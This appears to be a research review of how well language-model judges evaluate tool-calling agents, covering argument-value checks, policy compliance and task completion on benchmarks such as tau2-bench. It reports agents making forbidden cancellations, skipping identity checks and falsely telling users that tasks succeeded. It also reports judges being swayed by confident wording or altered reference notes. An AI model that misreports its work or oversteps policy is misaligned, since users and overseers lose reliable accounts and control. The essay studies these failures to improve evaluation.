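The judges' prompts tell them to default to 1.0 unless there is a clear structural violation. Suppose a judge followed this so faithfully that it gave 1 to everything. Its match on each measure would be $1-|p-1| = p$, so its alignment would simply equal the average score of the agent that wrote the calls. Verma and colleagues publish those averages, which makes the comparison easy. These are the figures for hard requests when the judge does not have the correct sequence:

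| Model that wrote the calls | Alignment of the six judges | Alignment of a judge that always answers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.0–73.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9–79.0% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4–81.2% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1–81.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3–84.6% | 84.5% |

(The last column is approximate, because the published averages may weight the types of workflow slightly differently.)

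On calls by Llama 3.3 70B, the best judges only match a judge that reads nothing. On the easy and medium versions, the judge that reads nothing would outscore all six. The judges do better on calls by GPT-5.4, where they gain 5.5 to 8.3 points, so they clearly detect some errors. But Verma and colleagues give 50% as the expected score of an "independent" judge, which makes an alignment of 80% look much more impressive than it is.

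This also changes how to read the main finding, that alignment falls as requests get harder and falls 1.5 times faster without the correct sequence. Average alignment across all judges and agents drops from 88.9% to 80.9% with the sequence and from 90.5% to 78.6% without it. A judge that always answers 1 would drop from 88.9% to 75.5%, because agents make more mistakes on vague requests. Most of the decline could therefore come from judges that pass nearly everything at every level. Some may also come from errors in the labels, since three language models checked a sample of the hard rewrites and all three agreed that the original sequence was still correct in only 77% of them.

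The announcement of *AgentJudgeBench* claims a "77–82% accuracy ceiling" on hard requests when the judge doesn't have the correct sequence, regardless of the judge's size. This holds for each judge's average over the five agents, which ranges from 77.9% to 79.7%. For individual agents, the figures range from 69.0% to 84.6% and depend far more on which agent wrote the calls than on which judge scored them, so no single figure would carry over to a new agent. The ceiling also depends on the prompt. Changing the default from 1.0 to 0.5 raised average alignment by 5.6 points on SmolLM3's calls and 4.1 on Llama 3.1 8B's, but by at most one point for the three stronger agents.

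Pairs of judges gave the same score 92.6% of the time on average when they weren't given the correct sequence, and 79.1% when they were. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the prompt pushing all the judges towards a score of 1, rather than to real consensus. For the same reason, using a panel of judges helps little. All six together reached 79.5% on hard requests, about the same as the best single judge.

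### When a reference makes a judge worse

Giving a judge the correct answer does not always improve its judgments. It helped GPT-4 on the mathematics questions of Zheng and colleagues, although GPT-4 had written the solution itself. In AgentJudgeBench, the correct sequence helped QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but lowered alignment by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Most of the decline was in sequence accuracy, where Gemini's match with the program fell from 80.4% to 64.2%.

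To find out why, Verma and colleagues replaced the correct reference sequence with one from an unrelated workflow of the same shape. On medium requests, Gemini scored 92.1% with no reference and 86.4% with either the right or the wrong one. QwQ-32B scored 92.0% both with the wrong reference and with none, so it seems to have ignored the unrelated sequence.

The results don't quite fit Verma and colleagues' description of Gemini as anchoring on whatever reference it receives. If Gemini had compared the agent's calls with an unrelated sequence, it should have rejected nearly all of them and its alignment should have collapsed. Instead, the content of the reference made no difference, but having a reference, or the slightly different prompt that goes with it, made Gemini a worse judge. The results on hard requests are difficult to interpret because the baselines disagree. Gemini scores 78.9%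 with the correct reference in the control experiment but 82.2% in the main results on calls by the same agent.

The mechanism is also unclear. The paper first suggests that judges mark down sensible orders that differ from the reference. But the program marks those down too, so this should raise alignment. The case studies show the opposite error, in which judges accept faulty orders. In one, a user asks whether a cloud bill will exceed the budget, and the agent's first call needs a predicted trend that no earlier step has produced. Gemini flags the missing input when it judges without the reference, but when given the reference it calls the two steps independent and gives full marks. Verma and colleagues picked these cases because they fit the pattern, so it's unclear how typical they are.

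### Reasoning, temperature and rubrics

Letting QwQ-32B reason before answering changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a similarly small effect, with a spread of at most 0.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for another. These results are solid for this task, but I would expect small effects when the prompt forbids the judge to look at values and defaults to full marks.

 

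Reasoning can matter more when the judge has to check values, as a later experiment with Qwen3.8 27B shows.

The effect of rubrics was uneven. The standard prompt includes a rubric that defines each of the four measures and how to score it, while a free-form alternative contains only an instruction to assess the calls. With Qwen3 32B judging Llama 3.3 70B, the rubric raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With QwQ-32B judging SmolLM3, it raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. The default score may explain part of this difference, because only the rubric includes an instruction to prefer 1.0. That preference raises alignment when the agent is usually right and lowers it when the agent is often wrong.

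### Five ways to arrive at a correct value

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, study the argument values that AgentJudgeBench leaves out. (This is a different paper from the MM-ToolSandBox study, whose first author is also called Ma.) Their judge sees a request, the most recent calls and results, and one proposed value, and returns the probability that the value is correct. They sort values by where they could have come from:

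- Visible: the value appears in the part of the conversation that the judge receives.
- History-only: it appears in the full record, but not in the part that the judge receives.
- Format: it matches something in the record after a change of format, such as a date written differently.
- Default: the schema specifies it for cases where the user doesn't mention the argument.
- No-source: none of these rules finds a match, for example because the agent had to infer the value.

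In one history-only case, an agent looks up a rental car using an ID from an earlier search result. The ID starts at character 2,946 of the 8,560-character result, but the judges' input keeps only the first 1,000 characters, following the common practice of trimming long tool results. All four judges reject the correct ID.

To measure this, Ma and colleagues set a threshold for each judge at which it accepts 80% of all correct values. If $A(p)$ is the share of correct values of type $p$ that it accepts at that threshold, the derivation gap is

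$$\text{Gap}(p) = A(\text{visible}) - A(p)$$

Qwen3.8 27B, for instance, accepts 86.6% of correct visible values on FC-RewardBench but only 50.5% of correct defaults, a gap of 36 points. All seven judges show a gap, including two (CLM and Jev) built to return a probability instead of text. The table shows the gap for the most affected type of value on each of three benchmarks. ComplexFuncBench has multi-step tasks with long tool results, and FinTrace has financial queries.

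| Judge | Defaults, FC-RewardBench | History-only, ComplexFuncBench | No-source, FinTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 32 | 67 | 28 |
| Jev | 20 | 59 | 27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21 | 77 | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 75 | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 36 | 57 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 56 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 51 | 81 | 32 |

Default values on FC-RewardBench are correct about as often as visible ones (77% against 75%), so their error rate doesn't justify a judge's distrust of them. History-only values on ComplexFuncBench are also correct as often as visible ones. The FinTrace column is weaker evidence that such distrust is misplaced, because only 45% of no-source values there are correct, against 97.5% of visible values.

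Missing text can't be the whole explanation either, because nothing is cut on FC-RewardBench and the judge can read the default in the schema. In one item, a user asks for details of someone's internships without naming an organisation, so the organisation argument should keep its default, "Not specified". All four judges in the follow-up tests score the call with this default below their thresholds, even with an added line that repeats the default.

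### Hiding the source of the right value

Ma and colleagues suspected that judges look for a statement of the value and accept whatever matches it. To test this, they moved one value out of each of 257 FC-RewardBench requests and into the result of an invented earlier call. The result lists eight saved items, and the request identifies the right one by an attribute that only it has. In one version the right item is second on the list, where the judge can see it, and in the other it is last, beyond the 1,000-character cut. A wrong item is visible at the top of the list in both versions.

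The four judges had AUROCs between 0.92 and 1.00 when the right item was visible, and between 0.40 and 0.49 when it was hidden. A judge that scored every value equally for lack of information should have an AUROC of about 0.5. When the hidden right value was compared only with the visible wrong one, the AUROCs were between 0.27 and 0.40, so all four judges tended to score the wrong value higher. The three judges that could take the full history returned to 0.98 or higher when they received it.

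Giving the judge the full history solves only part of the problem. On ComplexFuncBench, it narrowed the history-only gap by 38 to 63 points, but it didn't improve AUROC on no-source values for any of the three judges, and AUROC fell by 0.14 for Qwen3 8B. The judge has more text in which to find a value, but it still has to work out what the value should be.

### Deriving the expected value first

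The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, DeRef, gives that work to a second model. It reads the full history and the schema and knows which function the agent called, but it does not see the proposed value. For each argument it writes down the expected value and where it comes from, or states that the history doesn't settle it. The judge then reads this note along with its usual input. AUROC rose for all four judges on all three benchmarks:

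| Judge | FC-RewardBench | ComplexFuncBench | FinTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.89 |
| Jev | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.75 → 0.89 | 0.89 → 0.93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 → 0.89 | 0.67 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.79 → 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.92 |

The FC-RewardBench column covers 630 requests where the incorrect call has a wrong argument value. These are the most recent results on that benchmark, but they include no general-purpose frontier model as a judge, so it is unclear how well the strongest current models would do.

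The gain matters more for whole calls, because wrongly rejecting one argument is enough to reject the call. On ComplexFuncBench, the judges' AUROC for whole calls was 0.53 to 0.69 without the note and 0.67 to 0.86 with it. In the hidden-source test, the note brought all four judges back to at least 0.98.

Reasoning helps here too, though less. With the full history, Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.85 on ComplexFuncBench without reasoning and 0.90 with it. With the note, it scored 0.96 without reasoning and 0.95 with it. Hiding the proposed value from the second model also seems worthwhile. On ComplexFuncBench, that model endorsed 6.6% of the wrong values when it could see them, compared with 1.1% when they were hidden, although overall AUROC there was slightly higher when it could see the values.

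The main weakness of the method is that judges also follow incorrect notes. In one request, a user asks for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon. When the note gave the correct value, 17:00, all four judges accepted 17:00 and rejected 15:00. Ma and colleagues then changed only that value to 15:00, keeping the note's quotation of the user's words, and all four judges reversed both verdicts. Such complete reversals were rare (14 of 749 cases), but the average effect was large. On ComplexFuncBench and FC-RewardBench, the altered notes reduced acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points and raised acceptance of wrong ones by 20 to 58. This is much clearer evidence of anchoring than the Gemini result, because only one value in the prompt changed. A misleading tool result could therefore mislead the second model and, through it, the judge.

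Another limit is that the note usually names one value, so the judge may reject a different correct value. On FinTrace, the gap for no-source values also did not shrink for three of the four judges. Writing a note for ComplexFuncBench took about 7 seconds, while Qwen3.8 27B took roughly 0.1 seconds to judge a value. Writing notes may therefore be too slow for a check that runs before every call.

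DeRef also does not check whether the agent chose the right function. In the airline run, the second model would see that the agent had called `cancel_reservation` and would derive the customer's booking number. The agent had presumably used that number, so the judge would accept the argument and the forbidden cancellation would go through.

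## Checking compliance with a written policy

To reject the forbidden cancellation in Im's airline run, a judge has to compare the call with the policy. Under the benchmark's airline policy, an agent may cancel a booking if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if it is a business-class booking, or if the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason. A verdict on the agent's call then takes four steps:

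1. Find the clauses that apply. Here these are the four cancellation conditions, plus any rule about what the agent must do before changing data.
2. Establish the facts that the clauses depend on. The booking time, cabin class and insurance are in the reservation record, while the reason for cancelling has to come from the customer.
3. Decide what the agent was permitted to do. If none of the four conditions holds, it has to refuse.
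4. Compare this with what the agent did.

The software often won't catch mistakes in these steps. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), some functions in tau-bench and tau2-bench carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids.

An agent can also break a policy by skipping a required step, such as confirming who the customer is. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that procedural requirements like this make up 67.4% of tau2-bench's airline policy and nearly all of its retail and telecom policies. More than half of the telecom policy also prescribes an order of steps. A telecom agent may have to diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and verify the result without changing any data itself, so a judge that only looks at data changes would have nothing to check.

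### Skipped checks that end well

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking and says they made it that morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking date. If the customer was telling the truth, the final database is correct and the run passes the end-state check. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a near miss, because the agent skipped a check that the policy required but the outcome was still correct.

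They found near misses using ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into small programs that check a call before it changes any data. For each call that changed data in a finished run, they replayed the relevant programs. Whenever a program needed a fact, such as the booking date, they searched earlier in the run for a call that had retrieved it, through either the same function or another that returns the same information. If there was no such call and the final database was still correct, they counted a near miss.

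Six agents each made 200 runs on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Of the runs in which an agent tried to change data, between 8% and 17% were near misses, depending on the agent. Im quotes this range as a share of state-changing calls, but it is a share of runs. Near misses made up 4% to 8.5% of all runs. Even the 8% to 17% range understates how often a correct change depended on luck, because the denominator includes failed runs. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, tried to change data in 144 runs, but only about 78 of its 200 runs ended correctly.

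These rates depend heavily on the program that searches the run. One researcher read about 400 runs by two agents and found near misses in 7% of them. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 found the same cases. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found them all, but most of the runs it flagged were not near misses, and it would have given a rate of 17% to 20%. The published rates come from Claude's program, which nobody checked by hand on the other four agents. Agents most often skipped checking whether a new flight had the status "available". That status comes from one of two functions the researchers added to the benchmark, although agents could also get it from a flight search.

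*PolicyGuard* (2026) counts calls instead of runs. Without a guard, between 14.7% and 33.8% of the agents' state-changing calls came after a skipped check. These rates are not comparable with the per-run rates, since one run can contain several calls.

Whether a judge should flag a near miss depends on what the operator wants to know. An audit of the airline's data can ignore the near miss because the data is correct. But the agent would presumably have treated a dishonest customer the same way. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that offers discounts to members. When a patient mentions being a Gold member, nearly all agents calculate the price without looking up the membership.

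### Forbidden writes that judges accept

Im studied whether judges detect mistakes that do appear in the data. The agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, completed 24 runs on each of 90 airline and retail tasks, for a total of 2,160 runs. The main judge, also GPT-4.1-mini, read each conversation twice and gave a single pass-or-fail verdict each time. If the two verdicts differed, the run passed.

The judge failed only 95 runs, which helps explain both its 98.2% self-agreement and its 56.2% match with the end-state check. The end-state check failed 1,007 runs, and the judge passed 929 of these. A judge that passed every run would have matched the end-state check on 53.4% of runs, so reading the conversations improved the match by less than three percentage points. The high self-agreement also comes mostly from the judge passing nearly every run, since two sets of random verdicts with the same failure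 rate would match on about 90% of runs.

The 120 human-labelled runs help to show who was right. The two annotators, Im and a product manager from the same company, saw the policy, the full conversation and the data changes, but not the verdicts or the answer key. For each run they recorded whether the agent had handled the case correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether its decision to change the data or leave it alone was right. Because the sample was uneven, Im reweighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs.

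On the first question, the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs. According to the human labels, agents mishandled about 43% of runs, so the judge passed roughly 92% of the mishandled ones.

The main judge had read shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test on the 120 runs with full transcripts and added two stronger judges. The table converts the published shares into detection and false-alarm rates for mishandled cases. A run is "fully correct" if it has a "yes" on all three questions.

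| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11% | 2% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 9% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 21% | 8% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% | 23% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 100% | 74% | 0 | 40 |
| One-bit rule | 50% | 3% | 0 | 2 |
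| End-state check | 84% | 20% | 0 | 9 |

In the main test with shortened transcripts, GPT-4.1-mini approved all 11 forbidden writes, both with and without the policy. Supplying the missing text and the policy changed almost nothing, so their absence doesn't explain its failures. It apparently didn't carry out the four steps even when it had the information it needed.

GPT-5.6 Sol was better at judging whether agents had handled cases correctly when it did not have the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden writes but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. Without the policy, it passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes, but the gap between its detection and false-alarm rates was 47 points, compared with 26 with the policy.

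There are at least two possible explanations for this. Sol may have misapplied the policy, for instance by requiring conditions that aren't in it, or it may have found real breaches that the labels don't count. After a first round of labelling, the two annotators agreed to call a run compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes. A near miss would probably count as compliant under that rule, but a strict reader of the policy would flag it. Someone could test these explanations by reading Sol's reasons for the 40 rejections.

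### What the one-bit rule shows

The one-bit rule in the table is the rule from the airline example, which only compares whether the task called for a data change with whether one happened. Im emphasises that it caught all 11 forbidden writes, but this is true by definition. A run counted as a forbidden write if the agent made a change the task didn't call for and the annotators marked the decision as wrong, and the rule flags every run that meets the first condition.

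The rule's performance on the other mistakes is more informative. The annotators found 53 runs in which the decision about changing the data was wrong, and the rule caught 24 of them. In most of the runs it missed, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34 of the 53 but raised more false alarms. Im found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the two.

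The comparison also isn't quite fair to the judges, because the rule receives one fact from the answer key for each task. Im suggests that a live service could supply this fact by specifying whether a data change should follow each type of request. That would work for some requests but not for the airline cancellation, because customers with eligible and ineligible bookings make the same type of request, and the judge is meant to tell them apart.

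### When annotators disagree about the policy

None of the methods did well at judging whether the agent had followed the policy. Even GPT-5.6 Sol matched only 59.9% of the labels without the policy and 46.0% with it. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched 68.8%.

Part of the problem is that Im's judges gave only one verdict per run, which Im then compared with each of the three labels. A judge can pass a run because the agent followed the policy, or because the customer got what they wanted. It would be fairer to ask the judges directly whether the agent followed the policy.

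The labels are also shaky. In the first round, the two annotators agreed about policy compliance on 65.0% of runs, with a kappa of 0.317. They then met to settle the criterion about the final state and independently relabelled all 120 runs. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell to 0.306 because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided answers, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. The annotators were not careless in general, since their first-round kappa on whether the agent had handled the case correctly was 0.686.

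These labels can't support a ranking of judges on policy compliance, and Im doesn't offer one. The finding about forbidden writes is more reliable. When Im kept only labels on which the annotators had agreed independently, 10 of the 11 forbidden writes remained, and GPT-4.1-mini had passed them all. Still, 11 cases are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely, one of the two annotators designed the study, and all the judges come from one company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini date from April 2025, so the results are good evidence against using judges of that generation for this job but much weaker evidence about current ones.

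### Planted violations in CompliBench

When researchers plant violations, they don't have to decide afterwards whether the agent broke a rule. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had an agent serve simulated customers using an altered copy of the guidelines, then gave judges the original. In each conversation, they replaced 30% of the steps in the agent's workflow with incompatible versions. In half of the conversations, they also altered a conditional rule, such as one to transfer customers immediately if they ask for a human. They labelled a turn as a violation whenever the agent acted on an altered guideline.

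An alteration was kept only if one model confirmed that it changed the agent's reply and a second model, which had the original guideline, found no violation. This makes the violations harder to spot than random ones, but it could also let in changes that the second model accepted because they broke no rule. Most of the kept changes are presumably real violations, since the best judge flagged more than 90% of them.

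The finished benchmark has 318 airline, healthcare and insurance conversations, with 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations on average. For every turn by the agent, the judge has to name the guideline that applies and decide whether the agent violated it. The table gives the range over the three domains:

| Judge | Compliant turns: right guideline, no violation flagged | Violations flagged | Whole conversation right |
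|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83–90% | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Qwen3 8B | 44–49% | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The figures in the last column look poor mainly because a single error makes the whole conversation count as wrong. If errors were independent, a judge that was right on 90% of turns would get every turn right in only about 17% of conversations of this length. For the middle column, the judge doesn't have to name the right guideline, so the figures measure detection but not localisation.

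Yang and colleagues reviewed 464 of GPT-5's errors by hand. The most common one was picking the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57% of errors on compliant turns and 70% on violations. This can be harmless when the turn is compliant. In one conversation, the agent says goodbye after transferring a customer, and GPT-5 correctly finds no violation but cites the transfer rule instead of the one about ending calls. The error matters more on violations, because the agent's wrong action often resembles a different step of the workflow, and GPT-5 matches it to that step and judges it compliant.

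In its other errors, GPT-5 was often too strict on compliant turns, for example by demanding exact wording when the guideline allowed a paraphrase. It tended to be too lenient on violations, for example by accepting an agent that kept talking when it should have transferred the customer to a human.

A small amount of fine-tuning may fix many of these errors. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning written by GPT-5, and it then flagged more violations than GPT-5 in all three domains, including the two it had not trained on. However, the same procedure produced the training and test conversations, so the model may have learned to recognize this kind of alteration.

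These detection rates are much higher than those of Im's older judges, but the tasks are very different. In CompliBench, the violation is visible in the agent's words, so the judge rarely has to establish facts from a database. The judge also answers a specific question about each turn. The results mostly show how well judges find the right clause and compare it with the agent's reply, not whether they would notice, for example, that a booking was two days old.

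### Turning clauses into separate checks

Im considers checking individual clauses the main open problem. Someone would have to convert each clause into a condition that a program or a judge can test against single events in a run. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) had already built a similar system, AgentPex, which they describe in *Willful Disobedience*. A language model reads the agent's instructions and extracts explicit rules. For the airline, it produced 68 rules about the agent's replies and 36 about the order or combination of its actions. Separate judges, all using GPT-5 mini, compare the run with each group of rules and score it from 0 to 100. Ordinary code checks the rules that forbid one tool call directly after another.

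Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 tau2-bench runs by three models. AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had a perfect benchmark score. This resembles the "corrupt success" that Cao, Driouich and Thomas found in tau-bench, but many of the violations are trivial. In 449 of the 723 violations across all of Claude's runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a function in the same message. The policy forbids this, but it rarely harms anyone, and a few lines of code could detect it. AgentPex also flagged more serious faults, such as seven cases in which o4-mini changed an account without checking the customer's identity.

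Some of AgentPex's flags don't come from the policy. In one run, a customer asks the agent to cancel two duplicate bookings, and it does so correctly. AgentPex marks the run down because the agent didn't look up the bookings again afterwards, a step in a plan that AgentPex had generated for the task.

Sharma and colleagues did not compare the violations with human labels, so it is unclear how accurate the checks are. They did compare the score for the reply rules with the benchmark's result across airline, retail and telecom runs, and found an AUROC of 0.68. With an alarm threshold of 65, the score flagged 48% of failed runs. This is a weak test of the checks, since an agent can break a rule about its replies and still leave the database correct, or follow those rules and leave it wrong.

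Splitting a policy into many rules also creates more chances for false alarms. If each of the airline's 104 rules had a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the errors were independent, AgentPex would flag about 65% of runs in which the agent had broken no rule. Overlapping rules add to the problem, because one mistake can lower the agent's score on several of them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and warn that developers may start ignoring alarms if minor and serious violations are reported together.

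Separate checks can also miss violations when every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy, as *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes. For instance, an agent could issue several refunds that are each below the single-refund limit but together exceed the total it may pay out. Catching this requires a check that keeps a running total, which writing checks one step at a time would not produce.

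### Policies with more than one defensible reading

Even a perfect check can't settle whether an agent complied if the policy is ambiguous. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026), a follow-up to Cao's work on corrupt success, reports a clause-by-clause review of tau2-bench's policies. The review found 17 places where a competent agent could justify more than one action, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy.

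One ambiguity in the policy concerns basic economy tickets. The agent may upgrade the cabin but may not modify the flights, and the policy doesn't specify whether a customer can upgrade first and then change the flight as an ordinary economy passenger. Another concerns compensation for delays, which the agent can offer after "changing or cancelling the reservation". If this is a precondition, a customer who keeps the booking gets no compensation. If it only describes the usual case, that customer can still receive a certificate. The benchmark's answer key uses the second reading in two tasks, and agents succeeded in only 1 of 24 runs on those tasks.

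The cancellation rule has a similar problem. One of its four conditions is travel insurance, but elsewhere in the policy, insurance entitles a customer to a refund. The list could restrict all cancellations or only refunded ones, and GPT-5 interpreted it both ways in different runs of the same task. Im's account of the airline run and the benchmark's answer key both treat the list as restricting all cancellations. That is probably the more natural reading, but a judge that passed the run wouldn't necessarily have misread the policy.

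Cao found that these ambiguities affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. On those tasks, three agents succeeded in 37% of their runs, compared with 51% on the others, and their results varied more between attempts at the same task. Some of this could be a selection effect, because Cao looked for affected tasks among those with at least one failed run. The ambiguous tasks might also be harder for other reasons. Cao argues against this because the success rate of GPT-5, the strongest agent on the other tasks, was 32 percentage points lower on the ambiguous ones, while the other two agents' rates were only about 5 points lower, but with seven tasks this pattern is suggestive at best.

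Better evidence that the tasks were flawed comes from tau3-bench, the next version of the benchmark, which independently revised all seven. It changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, and a random selection of 29 would have about a 1.6% chance of including all seven. But it corrected individual tasks and left the policy as it was. Two of the tasks depend on the basic economy question, and tau3-bench gives them opposite answers, allowing the upgrade-then-change route in one and refusing it in the other.

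None of the retail tasks were affected, although the retail policy also has gaps. The retail functions enforce more of the rules. For example, once an agent has modified an order, the software rejects further changes, so it doesn't matter how the agent reads the clause about modifying an order only once. According to the airline policy, the airline software does not check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation.

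When a clause is ambiguous, a "violation" label used to validate a judge may only reflect which reading the annotator preferred. This may be one reason Im's annotators agreed so poorly about the policy, though nobody has checked whether they disagreed on the clauses Cao identified. Cao recommends auditing the policy before collecting labels, and accepting several outcomes where the text really is ambiguous. An operator, unlike a benchmark's users, can also rewrite the clause. One added sentence about upgraded basic economy tickets would settle the question for the agent, the annotators and the judge.

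## Deciding whether the task was done

Operators and benchmark designers often want one verdict per run on whether the agent did what the user asked. To give it, a judge has to know what the correct result would be, find out what the agent did, and compare the two. Published results vary widely on how well judges do this. In a June 2026 study, judges did barely better than guessing, while in an October 2026 study, a judge matched human labels on 97 of 100 runs. Differences between the judge models explain little of this gap, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly in the June study and well in two later ones.

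### Agents that claim success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, where an agent tells the user that a task is done but the environment shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent might write that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 when the database contains no such change. These runs look finished, so people are unlikely to investigate them.

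The main data are 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight models, taken from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Of these, 1,730 failed the end-state check. Agents claimed success in 616 of the failed runs, and in 753 they admitted failure, handed the customer to a human or stopped to ask for confirmation. The other 361 were unclear. False claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. By model, they ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

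Five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) then read about 95 false successes and 105 true successes. Advani tried five prompts with each judge. The basic prompt asked only whether the agent had completed the task. The others removed the agent's closing message, removed everything the agent had written, added a checklist, or told the judge to go through the run turn by turn. The 25 AUROCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Each has a margin of error of about 0.08 because there were so few runs, but the scores would be poor even if they were all 0.08 higher.

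Three of the judges also received the task specification, including the expected actions, and scored between 0.53 and 0.63. With the basic prompt, adding the specification raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, and barely changed Llama's. These gains are within the margin of error, so the specification may have helped a little or not at all. Advani concludes that judges have the information they need and fail to use it, since Sonnet's 0.632 with the specification is no better than its best score without it, 0.640. But the 0.640 came from a different prompt, which removed the closing message, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the specification.

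### Does confident language mislead judges?

Advani argues that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. All five judges ranked admitted failures as more suspect than false successes in 70% to 82% of comparisons. Advani calls this "anti-correlated with truth", but both kinds of run failed, so neither ranking is wrong. An agent's statement that it can't process a refund is good evidence that it didn't, and a judge should use it.

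Confident language is probably only part of the reason for the low scores, based on two other tests. In the first, removing the closing message changed the judges' AUROCs by between −0.02 and +0.08. If that message were the main problem, removing it should have helped much more. In the second, GPT-4o rewrote admissions of failure as confident claims of success and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. Since only the wording changed, this is clear evidence that wording can mislead a judge, but about three quarters of the verdicts stayed the same.

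### True claims labelled as false successes

The labels may explain another part. A run counted as a false success if it failed the end-state check and the closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" but none such as "I cannot". Human reviewers confirmed 92 of 100 such labels, but they checked only how the agent had closed the conversation, so the review did not establish that the agent's claims were false.

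Under this rule, the forbidden cancellation in Im's airline run would count as a false success if the agent told the customer that it had cancelled the booking. That claim would be true, and the agent's mistake was the cancellation itself. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed "the user's task" and did not give them the airline's policy. The customer's task was to cancel, so a judge that answered "yes" would answer the question correctly but still lose points.

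Nobody has counted how many of the 616 runs are like this. Others may be successes that the answer key wrongly rejects, given that tau3-bench later changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks.

The results on AppWorld have a more basic problem. In this benchmark, agents write code to operate simulated personal apps, such as email and payments, and some record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani collected 1,879 failed runs, which agents had recorded as 1,425 successes and 454 failures. Three judges then read the sequences of calls from 100 runs of each kind. None distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC above 0.54, even when the prompt included the task. Advani suggests that the judges took long sequences of calls as a sign of completion, but reports no direct test of this.

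None of the 200 runs succeeded, so the right answer to "Did the agent complete its task?" was always "no". The AUROC of 0.54 measures only whether judges found failures with false reports more suspect than failures with honest ones, and they had no reason to. It is therefore not evidence about whether judges can tell failed runs from successful ones.

### A text classifier that beat the judges

Advani also trained simple classifiers on labelled runs to detect false success from counts of the words and word pairs in the agent's closing message. The main classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks outside its training data, and it takes about a millisecond per run. A similar classifier that uses the names of the agent's calls reached 0.95 on AppWorld. Despite these scores, programs this crude are probably not better than language models at recognising failure.

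The comparison favours the classifier, partly because it learned from thousands of labelled runs while the judges saw no examples. When Advani trained classifiers on the airline domain and tested them on retail, or the reverse, the best average AUROC was only about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised one type of classifier to 0.83 but lowered another to 0.54.

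The labelling method also helps the classifier. Every false success contains, by definition, a phrase that claims success, while a true success can end in any way, including with a correct refusal. The classifier can therefore clear many runs just because they contain no such phrase, and its two most important features were "has been" and "successfully". Advani found that masking the top 30 features barely changed AUROC, and that removing the closing message lowered it by only 0.01. But in both tests the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, so the classifier may have learned which tasks often go wrong.

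It may also have learned to recognise telecom runs, which make up 44% of the true successes but only 15 of the 616 false ones. A rule that flagged every airline and retail run and cleared every telecom run would have an AUROC of about 0.71. The judges' test set was balanced across domains as far as possible, so this shortcut would have helped them less.

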